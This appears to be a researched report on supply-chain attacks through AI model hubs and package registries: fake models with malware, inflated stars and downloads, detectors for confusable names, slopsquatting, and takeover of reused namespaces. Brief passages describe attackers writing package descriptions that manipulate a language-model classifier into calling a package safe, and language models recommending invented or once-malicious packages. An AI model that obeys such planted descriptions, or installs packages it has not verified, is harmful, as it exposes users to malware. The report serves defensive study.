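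Novelty is only one source of the demand that attackers exploit. The security company Kaspersky detected more than 92,000 attacks in 2026 that used malware disguised as AI apps. Fake versions of ChatGPT accounted for 49%, and Claude and Google's Gemini for 18% each, according to TelecomTalk. These brands are long established, but the figures don't separate attacks that used a new release's name from those that used only the brand.

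### What the victim had to do

In each case, the malware started only after the user did more than find the false name. The extra step differed from case to case, as did the defences that would have worked.

| False product | What started the malware | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter and anthfu's models | Running a script from the repository | Refusing to run the script |
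| False Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Loading the model with trust_remote_code on | Leaving the setting off |
| llama-3.2-1b-tuned | Loading it with trust_remote_code on, or with outdated or unprotected software | Leaving the setting off and using current, protected software |
| deepseeek and deepseekai | Installing the package and typing its command | Checking the package's name and publisher before installing it |
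| Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop | Opening a downloaded program | Downloading only from Anthropic's site |

The fake Privacy Filter bypassed the protections built into model formats and loading software because victims ran its script themselves. The script would have stolen a user's passwords even if they had insisted on safetensors and left trust_remote_code off. The attacker had to persuade each victim to run it, but a model card copied from OpenAI made the request look normal.

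Operators needed less persuading to run the fake Qwen2 models if they had already turned on trust_remote_code for another model. The setting has legitimate uses, especially for new designs that the standard libraries don't yet support, so advice never to use it would keep some people from running new models. The problem extends beyond Hugging Face. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied code that runs during loading on several hubs, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

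For a time, leaving the setting off did not fully protect users either. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the user had refused permission, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Hugging Face had fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, but users of older versions remained exposed.

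A company that refused to use any repository or package less than a week old would have avoided the DeepSeek packages, which PyPI removed within an hour, and the AI agent's models, which Hugging Face disabled on the day they appeared. It would probably have avoided the false Privacy Filter too. The rule would have given less protection against anthfu's repositories, which HiddenLayer reported about two weeks after their upload, or against the Qwen2 campaign, which began in September and still had a model online when Pluto Security published its report in October.

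## How far can stars, likes and download counts be trusted?

The false Privacy Filter was among the most prominent models on Hugging Face when HiddenLayer found it, so its popularity would have reassured a user who checked it before running the model. Many developers rely on stars, likes and download counts because inspecting code takes time and skill, as Shen and Sood (2026) note in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. But each figure records only a narrow kind of activity, and an attacker can easily produce most of it.

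### What each number counts

People star a GitHub repository to bookmark it, show approval or support its maintainer, and they may never have run the code. Likes on Hugging Face serve a similar purpose for models. Each account can give a repository only one star or like, so faking hundreds of them takes hundreds of accounts. Download counts have no such limit, because one machine can request the same file repeatedly.

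Trending lists rank repositories by recent attention, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published its formula. In the hub's forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether the ranking considers downloads, likes or updates, and was told that the formula was probably not public. The false Privacy Filter reached first place in under 18 hours, so the ranking must give a lot of weight to recent activity. This helps people find new models, but it also lets an impostor reach the top without a long history.

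### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model can consist of dozens of files, and counting every file downloaded would inflate the total. The hub therefore counts requests for certain "query files", according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The default is config.json, a small configuration file, though some software libraries specify other files.

Every request for a query file counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without transferring it. The count can therefore rise without anyone downloading the model's weights. A program that checks whether its stored copy is current may add to the count each time it starts.

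The hub counts each GGUF file separately because each one usually contains a complete model. Someone who downloads a whole repository with ten quantized versions in this format could therefore add ten downloads. For datasets, the hub combines all downloads from a repository by the same IP address within five minutes into one, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. The rules for models don't mention combining downloads this way.

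Download counts can also be too low. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the hub did not count downloads of their model made through a direct link or the Python library. The publisher added a config.yaml file that had nothing to do with the model, and the hub counted requests for that file. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers may also appear as a single download.

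*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open language models, says that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download totals, especially for small models, while stored copies hide some real use. It still found that Hugging Face's figures were strongly correlated with all the other usage data available. The figures can therefore be good enough to compare large families of models, where many of the errors may even out, but still be misleading about one new repository.

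Even a model's all-time download total can fall. A user who recorded these totals daily found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% of its total over the same days. In the resulting thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, someone replying for the hub said the team was working on this known issue but didn't explain the cause. The hub might have been removing bot traffic or correcting an error, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

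### The false Privacy Filter's numbers

The fake Privacy Filter had 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or nearly four a second. A simple script could have made many of them. HiddenLayer didn't estimate how many were genuine.

Even an accurate download count would not have shown the number of victims, because the malware affected only Windows users who ran the script. Some downloads may also have come from researchers examining the files.

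The likes offer stronger evidence of manipulation because each one came from a named account. HiddenLayer sorted the 667 accounts by the form of their names:

- 504 had a first name and a surname joined by a hyphen, followed by three digits.
- 153 had an adjective and a noun run together, followed by four digits.
- 10 followed neither pattern.

Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns, which is hard to explain if the users were independent. A single account with such a name would be weak evidence of fakery, since real people choose names like these and some websites suggest them. If all 657 accounts were fake, the repository had at most ten genuine likes.

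Download totals for other malicious models need the same caution, even without signs of manipulation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the total for the five models Düzgün found was still rising when the findings appeared. Some of the later requests may have come from people investigating the report.

Investigators can estimate the number of victims more accurately by examining the data the malware sent back, as JFrog did with the AI agent's fake models, according to ThreatRoundup. This method can miss victims whose data went elsewhere, but it does count machines on which the code ran.

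### How researchers found six million suspicious stars

The largest study of faked popularity concerns GitHub, where anyone can see which accounts starred a repository and when. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) examined 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. StarScout, the program built for the study, looks for two patterns that sellers of fake stars would find hard to avoid.

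One pattern StarScout looked for was an account that had starred a single repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. A real person might join GitHub, star a friend's project and never return, so StarScout ignored these accounts unless the repository had at least 50 suspicious stars. The researchers chose this threshold because sellers often require a minimum order of 50 stars.

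The other pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. A seller who reuses accounts produces this pattern even if the accounts look realistic, because the seller has to deliver each order quickly. StarScout searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. It used CopyCatch, a method Facebook had used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository, adjusts the 30-day window and enlarges the group as far as it can. It doesn't try every combination, so it can miss some groups.

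StarScout flagged about 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories, roughly 1.8% of all the stars examined. Coordinated groups accounted for 4.93 million of the flagged stars.

Some of these repositories had not bought stars, because fake accounts also star famous projects, probably to look normal. The researchers kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspicious stars in a single month, where those stars made up more than half of that month's total and more than 10% of the repository's stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, involving 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

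### How reliable was the detector?

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware operation, the Stargazer Ghost Network, which had used suspicious accounts to promote its repositories. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the 15,672 accounts (76%).

StarScout's false positives were harder to measure, because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star was fake. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared. About 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

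These differences are too large to be chance, and they support the detector's judgement of whole repositories. They don't show that every flagged star was bought, because GitHub may have deleted a repository for malware or copyright infringement, whatever the source of its stars. The additional filter clearly mattered. Of all the repositories that StarScout flagged because of nearly inactive accounts, only 14% had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that remained after the filter was applied.

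### What the stars promoted

Fake-star campaigns grew sharply in 2024. He and colleagues found that 3,499 repositories had suspected campaigns in July, about one in six of those that received at least 50 stars that month.

The researchers couldn't read most of the deleted repositories, but they had the names, many of which advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or cheats for computer games. Repositories with similar names that were still online often contained malware, so the researchers inferred that most of the deleted ones probably had too. This is reasonable, but the names alone aren't proof.

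They then read the documentation of three groups of surviving repositories: all those that had reached GitHub's trending list, all those with software on a package registry, and a random sample of the rest.

| Type of repository | Reached trending (78) | On a package registry (229) | Sample of the rest (299) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam or phishing | 20.5% | 9.6% | 31.1% |
| AI | 32.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
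| Blockchain | 12.8% | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Tools and applications | 19.2% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demonstrations | 5.1% | 2.6% | 20.4% |

AI projects were the largest group among those that reached the trending list. Many of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or start-ups' products, whose owners might want to impress investors or employers, so a suspicious star count is not proof of malware.

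One malicious repository first looked like a Python machine-learning project. Its owner added a link to malware six months after creating it, so a user who checked it in the first months would have found nothing dangerous. StarScout flagged 197 of its stars, and 175 of those were still there more than a year later.

People have continued to use fake popularity to promote game cheats. In late 2026, JFrog found 1,559 GitHub repositories and 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages normally used for AI demonstrations) that advertised cheats and similar tools. Some of the GitHub accounts had exchanged about 340,000 stars, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026). One of the installers contained a Windows program that steals information, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026).

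### Does faked popularity attract real users?

Hao He and colleagues also examined whether repositories with fake stars went on to gain real ones. They compared each repository's monthly figures with its earlier ones, allowing for differences between repositories. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by only 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After those two months, a larger stock of fake stars went with slightly fewer new real stars.

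This is a correlation, and poor management could explain part of it, since maintainers who don't know how to build a following may be both more likely to buy stars and less likely to attract real ones. The result should discourage start-ups that hope to grow by buying stars, but attackers spreading malware don't need a lasting audience. About 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days. The analysis required several months of data from each repository, so it can't show how well fake stars worked for the shortest campaigns.

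Shen and Sood tested the effect with two experiments in 2023. They took 622 new Python packages with GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive stars from people they knew. For 25 of those 100, they also bought 50 stars each. All the bought stars came from accounts created around 20 April, about three weeks before the purchase. The typical repository with bought stars ended up with 69 more stars than the untreated ones, but its package had no detectable increase in downloads over the following months.

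In the other experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 PyPI packages 100 times, with 19,102 untouched packages as a control group. The extra downloads didn't lead to more downloads by others or to more activity on GitHub. In PyPI's statistics, the script's downloads looked like human downloads. PyPI records which program made each download, which helps analysts exclude known bots but not somebody who runs an ordinary installer repeatedly.

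These results make it less likely that a few dozen stars will persuade many developers to install a package, but they provide little evidence about a repository with 244,000 downloads at the top of a trending list. Shen and Sood deliberately kept their intervention too small to push anything onto GitHub's trending list, and their download experiment couldn't rule out an average increase of as much as 73%. An attacker may also be satisfied with a single victim at the right company, and no experiment of this kind could detect an effect that small.

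Getting onto a trending list may matter more than the counts, because it brings a repository to people who weren't looking for it. GitHub's list seems fairly resistant to manipulation, since only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns appeared on it. However, the archive He and colleagues used covered only five programming languages and must have missed some. There is no comparable figure for Hugging Face, but the false Privacy Filter shows that its list was vulnerable in May 2026.

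### What does it cost to look popular?

In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers offering GitHub stars for $0.10 to $1.62 each, and several promised delivery within hours. At those prices, 667 stars would cost about $67 to $1,080. Hugging Face likes may have different prices, but anyone able to create accounts automatically could avoid paying a seller.

Cheap purchased stars tend not to last, but they can still help an attacker whose repository needs to look popular for only a few days. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl et al., 2025) cites a price of €0.08 for stars that GitHub removed within a month, and €0.80 for stars from accounts that were harder to detect.

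Downloads are easier to fake than stars or likes because they don't require an account. Swierzy and colleagues found free software that inflates download counts on npm, and they saw no sign that the registry limits how many downloads it counts from one IP address. They suggested counting each address only once a day. An attacker with many addresses could still get around this, but it would cost more.

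Even use by other software can be faked. After a project called tea began offering rewards to open-source developers whose packages were widely used, people flooded npm with packages created mainly to depend on other packages. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 of these, about 2% of the registry. They accounted for 532 of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents. But when the researchers also counted indirect dependents (packages that depend on a package through another one), none of the fakes reached the top 1,000. Getting established projects to use a package is much harder than creating thousands of packages.

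### When is popularity evidence?

The advice to prefer popular models works best for older ones. When many independent people have used a model steadily for years, someone has had a chance to notice a problem, and Swierzy and colleagues considered a metric's history the hardest part to fake. They also recommended checking whether projects already known to be trustworthy use the model. A new release has neither a history nor established users, so its popularity figures are least reliable in the days when impostors are most active.

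Visitors to Hugging Face mostly see current totals. An organization with a paid plan can get detailed download statistics for its own models, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. An outsider who wants a history for someone else's model has to record the public counts over time, and those counts may later change.

Comparing a repository's likes with its downloads helps only a little, because the two are weakly related across the hub as a whole. Their rank correlation was 0.36 in the February 2026 data used in *Learning From the Best* (2026). (A value of 1 would mean that both put models in the same order, and 0 that there was no such relationship.) The false Privacy Filter had one like for every 366 downloads, which might seem suspicious, but many legitimate models would also look odd by this test.

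Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 popular models for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. Models with more downloads and likes were slightly better on some measures and worse on others.

Platforms could make these counts more informative. Shen and Sood proposed that GitHub show how quickly a repository gained its stars and how old the accounts behind them were. On Hugging Face, similar information about likes could have exposed the false Privacy Filter's sudden rise. He et al. suggested giving more weight to active accounts and hiding suspicious stars from the count. They also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but remained online, which suggests that GitHub doesn't always check what a fake account promoted.

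Security companies can also warn their customers. Socket, for example, added StarScout's results to its product, which then raised alerts for 283 of about two million customers' software inventories. These alerts show that packages promoted with suspicious stars had reached real companies.

AI coding agents may be easier to mislead than the developers in these studies, because agents can choose and install software with little human review. Shen and Sood proposed an experiment in which agents choose between packages while researchers vary the star and download counts. It would measure how much weight agents give these numbers, and would not require deceiving real developers.

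## Can software spot a confusable name in time?

A program can compare a new name with thousands of others and, unlike a person, always distinguishes a zero from the letter O. Most detectors start from edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one name into another. AI0rg is one edit away from AIOrg, so a detector that flags every new name within one or two edits of a well-known one would catch it.

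The same detector would miss the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found, because changing "openai" to "open-oss" takes four edits, two replacements and two additions. It would flag "Qwen3-8B" and "Qwen3-4B", two sizes of the same Alibaba model, because they are one edit apart. A threshold of four edits would catch "open-oss" but would also flag unrelated names such as "orange", which is four edits from "openai".

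### Adding popularity

One early way to reduce alarms was to consider a package's popularity as well as the spelling of its name. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that intercepts requests to install packages from npm or PyPI. If few people use the requested package and its name resembles a popular package's name, SpellBound warns the developer before the download and suggests the name they probably wanted.

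SpellBound is designed to ignore unlikely mistakes. For example, an attacker once uploaded js-sxa3 to imitate js-sha3, a package for the SHA-3 algorithm. The X and H keys are far apart, and anyone who wants the package knows the algorithm's name, so Taylor and colleagues accepted missing such cases to reduce warnings.

The program found an npm package called loadsh, whose name swaps two letters of the very popular lodash. Another 63 packages depended on it. The researchers emailed the maintainers of those packages, and all three who replied had meant to use lodash. loadsh contained no malware, but it was a copy of an old version of lodash with known security flaws, so its users had missed the fixes. npm took over the name after the researchers reported it.

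SpellBound gave warnings for 0.5% of installations and made installing a package 2.5% slower. If all of npm's weekly downloads, about 17.9 billion, had gone through SpellBound, it would have produced nearly 90 million warnings a week, mostly in automated systems where nobody would have read them.

### Beyond spelling mistakes

Attackers have many ways to make a name confusing without misspelling it. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,232 documented attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) and sorted them into 13 classes. The table shows some of these classes, with the number of edits between the two names. The row with a different owner is from *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), which added classes for registries where names include an owner.

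| Change | Known name | Confusing name | Edits apart |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Similar-looking letter | django | diango | 1 |
| Swapped letters | express | experss | 2 |
| Owner merged into the name | @cicada/render | cicada-render | 2 |
| Different familiar word | discord.js | discord.app | 3 |
| Word with a similar meaning | bz2file | bzip | 4 |
| Different owner | meta-llama | facebook-llama | 7 |
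| Added prefix | dateutil | python3-dateutil | 8 |
| Reordered words | python-nmap | nmap-python | 10 |

A threshold of two would catch only the first three rows. How much this matters depends on how often attackers use the other methods. Neupane and colleagues found that 82% of the attacks involved something more specific than a one-character error. That share drops to 43% without one RubyGems campaign, in which somebody generated more than 700 names by changing hyphens and underscores.

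Misspellings made up an even smaller share in a newer count. Sonatype, which sells software security tools, classed only 9% of malicious packages as misspellings and 91% as naming variants, which include added words and altered owners. The sample contained 4,309 packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The two studies used different categories, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly attackers changed their methods.

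Programs can search for some of these changes directly. To find reordered words, Neupane and colleagues split each name into words, sorted the words and compared the results. Splitting was difficult because names such as html5lib run words together and include abbreviations that aren't in a dictionary, so the researchers built a vocabulary of 10,425 terms from 1.9 million package names.

To find words with similar meanings, they used FastText, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings, even if they share few letters.

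The researchers then compared about 1.7 million little-used npm packages with 24,871 popular ones and flagged 360,333 pairs. That was one in about 114,000 of the pairs compared, but still far too many to investigate by hand. Most matches came from two broad rules, one for names with added words and one for names that replace a word with another familiar one.

They also asked people with programming experience to judge a sample of the matches. Participants rated 77% of those from the most effective rules as at least potentially confusing, and 18% as highly confusing. A confusing name doesn't show bad intent, though. According to Neupane and colleagues, whoever registered loadsh did so to keep the name away from attackers.

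### How ConfuGuard works

ConfuGuard, originally called TypoSmart, was among the first of these detectors to cover AI models. Jiang and colleagues built it for six registries, including npm, PyPI and Hugging Face. It first looks for similar names, then uses other information about each package to filter out harmless matches.

ConfuGuard starts with a list of popular names that an attacker might imitate. A package on npm or PyPI joins the list when it has 5,000 downloads a week, while the threshold for a model on Hugging Face is 1,000 downloads. ConfuGuard compares less popular names with this list, but it compares a name on the list only with others that have at least ten times as many downloads.

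The next step is to create embeddings. The researchers trained FastText further on about 9.1 million package names so that it would learn how programmers use words. ConfuGuard compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position in each list. The bottom adjusts for the lengths of the two lists when they are drawn as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common.

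ConfuGuard normally flags a name if it is within two edits of a name on the list or has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 to one. For a model on Hugging Face, it makes separate embeddings for the owner and the model name, because a single embedding would make all of one owner's models look alike. The similarity thresholds are then 0.99 for the model name and 0.9 for the owner, so the model names must be almost identical while the owner names can differ more.

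Comparing every name with every popular one would take too long, so ConfuGuard keeps the embeddings in an index that links each one to others nearby. A search follows these links towards the closest match, which is much faster but can miss a match. The program then ranks the candidates by spelling, sound and shared fragments, and passes the two closest to the final step.

That step uses more than a dozen rules to separate imitations from innocent lookalikes. Some of them count in a package's favour:

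- Its description shows that it does something different from the popular package.
- The same person maintains both.
- It has had more than five versions or an update in the past 30 days.
- It belongs to an organization on an approved list.

ConfuGuard counts it against a package if documentation is missing or if the description is nearly identical to the popular package's. It uses a language model to read the descriptions when a rule requires judgement, and adds up the results, giving some rules more weight than others.

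An attacker can satisfy several of these rules. For example, a newly published impostor package counts as updated in the past 30 days. Jiang and colleagues also warn that attackers could write a description that manipulates the language model into classifying the package as safe.

### What ConfuGuard catches and misses

The researchers tested the name comparison on 1,239 pairs of names from real attacks. The specially trained embeddings matched 90% of them, compared with 80% for edit distance. The embeddings also wrongly matched about 4% of unrelated pairs, while edit distance matched almost none. These unrelated pairs were random, so the test provides little evidence about legitimate names that resemble each other, which are the harder problem.

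On Hugging Face, the search found the impostor facebook-llama, whose name is seven edits from meta-llama. It also found that the account TheBlock had copied a model name from TheBloke, a re-uploader whose version had 92,000 downloads a month. The two owner names are two edits apart, so a simpler detector could have caught this pair too. Jiang and colleagues called TheBlock's model suspicious but didn't report any malware in it.

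The version of *ConfuGuard* for a 2026 software engineering conference covers seven registries and reports that the metadata rules cut the false positive rate from 80% to 28%. Checking the metadata takes an average of 14 seconds per package, fast enough for a registry to check new uploads. By the time of that version, analysts at a security company that uses the program had confirmed 630 attacks.

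Across a whole registry, ConfuGuard would wrongly flag much less than 28% of innocent packages, since most names resemble nothing on the list. In an earlier version of the study, the equivalent starting figure was 77%, from a sample of packages that an older detector had already flagged. Of the 601 packages in that sample that were still available, 464 were harmless.

In a test on 443 packages from known attacks, the rules also wrongly cleared about one in eight. One reason was that npm had taken over some of the names after removing the malware, so the packages now appeared to have a trustworthy maintainer.

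Of the first 301 attacks that analysts confirmed, only 63 contained malware. Another 230 were "stealthy", meaning that the package seemed intended to deceive people but did nothing harmful yet. It makes sense to count these because in 32 of 240 earlier attacks on npm, the attacker added malware at least five days after first uploading the package. But the analysts had to infer the owner's intent and may sometimes have been wrong.

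By the time analysts had confirmed those 301 cases, another 37,266 were waiting for review. The fake Privacy Filter topped the trending list in less than a day, so an impostor at the back of such a queue could do a lot of damage before anyone looked at it.

False alarms can also cause problems. ConfuGuard flagged one package because it had a familiar-looking name and no documentation. The package belonged to a customer of the security company, who complained that the alert had harmed their reputation. The company then added its customers to the approved list.

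### Why model names are harder to compare

Methods built for packages work less well on models because people name models differently. Popular packages have names such as chalk and requests, which reveal little about what the packages contain. In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and analysed 14,296 model names. They found that model names often describe the model's design, size and training data. For example, deberta-base-uncased is a DeBERTa model of the "base" size that ignores capital letters.

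Legitimate models therefore have names that share most of their characters with many others, and the names of two sizes can differ by a single character. Embeddings don't solve this, because "Qwen3-8B" and "Qwen3-4B" are similar in meaning as well as spelling. An identical model name under a new owner is strong evidence of copying, but most copies are legitimate.

ConfuGuard looks for a similar owner name, so it can't help when the attacker doesn't try to imitate one. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues excluded cases on Hugging Face where both the owner and the model name had changed, because they thought users were unlikely to confuse such names with the originals and had seen no such attacks. But MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the most popular of the false Qwen2 models, differed from the original in both parts and was still downloaded.

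The list of popular names can also help an attacker. The fake Privacy Filter had 244,000 downloads, far above the 1,000 needed to join the list. If ConfuGuard had checked the fake then, it would have compared it only with models that had at least 2.44 million downloads, which might have excluded OpenAI's genuine version. Checking it at upload would have avoided this problem, provided that the real model, then about two weeks old or less, was already on the list.

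Software can also compare a repository's name with its files. Jiang, Kim and colleagues built a program called DARA that predicts a model's type from its structure. It was right 94% of the time, so it could flag a repository that has Llama in its name but contains a model from another family. It wouldn't detect an impostor who has copied the genuine model and added a malicious script.

Comparing the suspect package's files with the original's might reveal that script. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares two packages' sizes, file lists, code and the other packages they depend on. It produced 11% to 35% fewer false positives than ConfuGuard and another detector. The method assumes that an attacker can't add malicious behaviour to a copy without leaving noticeable differences.

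AgentGuard's database covers 34 registries but not Hugging Face. Its method would need changes for models, since a legitimate quantized copy differs from the original in files and size. Comparing file lists could still have shown that Open-OSS/privacy-filter contained setup scripts that OpenAI's repository did not.

### Few attackers among many names

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In a 2025 study, Ningyuan Li's team examined 127,011 organizations on Hugging Face and judged about 15 of them openly malicious. A detector that caught all 15 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,270 false alarms, and only about one alert in 86 would be right. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need more than five working weeks to check them all.

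For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.012%, or one organization in 8,500. People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to overlook how rare true cases are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Neupane and colleagues designed their rules with this in mind, preferring to miss some confusing names rather than flag too many harmless ones.

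The task becomes easier if the hub first narrows the search to organizations with lookalike names. Only 302 of the organizations had such names, and one person could check those in a little over a week. This search would still miss attackers who don't imitate an owner's name, and the hub would have to repeat it as new accounts appeared.

Instead of removing a suspicious repository after an alert, a hub could keep it off the trending list until somebody has checked it. This would do little harm to an honest publisher, and the false Privacy Filter would have reached far fewer people.

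### Checks when someone registers a name

A registry can also refuse a confusing name before anyone downloads the package. npm introduced such a rule in 2017, after an attacker used the name crossenv to imitate a package called cross-env and steal passwords and keys. When somebody publishes a new package, npm compares its name with existing names, ignoring dots, hyphens and underscores. If two match, npm blocks the new package and suggests publishing it under the publisher's username. npm had previously reviewed similar names by hand, according to its *New Package Moniker rules*.

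The rule rarely needs human judgement, but it catches only one kind of imitation, so it would have stopped crossenv but not loadsh. In December 2025, lodas, lodah and 1odash were all registered on npm, according to *Typosquatting in Package Managers* (2025).

npm may now block more than changes in punctuation. The documentation for pkgstats' *can-i-publish*, a program that checks whether a name is available, shows npm's filter rejecting "dxkit" because it resembles degit, pdfkit and exit. All three are two edits away. If npm applies this threshold generally, it must reject many innocent short names, because a change of two letters in a five-letter name often produces an unrelated word.

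PyPI treats some different spellings as the same name and keeps a list of prohibited names. The Rust language's registry, crates.io, uses a detector called typomania. But registries don't necessarily check names that people already hold. npm's *Dispute Resolution* says that npm does not proactively scan for squatted packages, meaning names that someone has reserved but not used.

Hugging Face accepts any unclaimed name for an organization. A rule like npm's would stop an outsider from registering "open-ai" while OpenAI holds "openai". But it would also protect an outsider who registered first. After somebody else registered "jina-ai", for example, the rule would have prevented the company Jina AI from switching to "jinaai".

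### Names that language models invent

When a programmer asks a language model for code, it sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name so that anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package. A detector that looks for imitations of real package names may miss this attack, because the invented name may not resemble any of them.

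In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming tasks to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Churilov counted a package as invented if it didn't exist when the model recommended it, and checked names against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. An earlier study of models from 2024 found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so open models improved the most. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the new study with downloadable weights, had a rate of 4.8%. All five models came out by March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

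An attacker would benefit most from a name that many models invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one edit away from a real package's name. Churilov didn't use a threshold of two edits, which 81 of the 104 would have met, because PyPI and npm together have about five million names. With so many names in use, being within two edits of a real one is weak evidence that an invented name resembles a particular package.

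So far, few people seem to have registered these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or people trying to keep the names from attackers. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

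The models still recommended at least 23 other names that had hosted malware, even though the registries had removed the packages. Registries can block names they know about, but PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the names on the original list open to registration.

The study covered only packages, and nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for AI models. Two-part model names should offer some protection. If a language model invents AIOrg/Translator_v9, an outsider can't publish under that name because AIOrg controls the namespace. Four of the 104 package names were similarly safe because they belonged to an npm organization. An attacker could use an invented model name only if the owner name was also available.

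Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes a related attack on hubs such as Hugging Face. The attack builds on dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal software, and the company's programs fetch the public package by mistake. The attacker gets these names from real projects, so the attack is not evidence that criminals are already registering model names invented by AI. Language models can also recommend a model that existed when they were trained but whose owner has since deleted the account, leaving the namespace free.

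## What happens to a model's name when its owner leaves?

When a model's owner leaves Hugging Face, someone else may be able to register the owner's name and receive the requests that old programs still send to it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explained this attack for Unit 42 in *Model Namespace Reuse*, using an invented company called DentalAI as the example.

### A deleted account

DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images, and other developers build it into diagnostic tools and medical platforms. DentalAI then deletes its organization on the hub. Requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry fail with a 404 error, and tools that need to download the model stop working.

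An attacker notices that the name DentalAI is free, registers it and uploads a tampered model called toothfAIry. The tools' requests, which had been failing, now succeed. The name in the tools' code was always correct, so checking its spelling would not expose the attack. An operator who had seen the error could easily assume that a temporary fault had ended.

The error works as a warning only if someone runs the program while the name is free, so a person who opens an old tutorial once a year might never see it.

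### A transferred model

In the second version of the story, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves toothfAIry to its own organization. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to Dentalligence/toothfAIry (HTTP status 307), so the tools keep working. The administrators then delete the old DentalAI organization.

The redirect continues to work after the account is gone, but it stops working if an attacker registers the name DentalAI and creates a new model called toothfAIry. The table shows what a program receives when it requests DentalAI/toothfAIry.

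| Stage | Account deleted | Model transferred, then account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owner leaves | DentalAI's model | DentalAI's model |
| After the owner leaves | Error 404 | Redirect 307 to Dentalligence's copy |
| After a stranger recreates the name | The stranger's model | The stranger's model |

The second case is harder to notice because the program never fails. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* also points out that a takeover without downtime may arouse less suspicion. Developers had no reason to replace the old name, so many probably still use it.

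The takeover also removes a clue that the original owner has left. While the redirect works, anyone who looks closely can see that the old name leads to a different owner and that the old account is gone. After the takeover, the old name leads directly to a model again.

Letting a new repository override a redirect helps owners who reuse their own repository names. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos described renaming a repository, deleting it and creating another under the original name. The browser kept going to the deleted one. The reply blamed the browser's stored copy of the redirect and mentioned a change to the hub that should prevent the problem. The same override also helps a stranger who registers someone else's old name.

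### AI Jacking in 2023

Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* had already described the problem under the name AI Jacking. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* is a reprint from October 2023.

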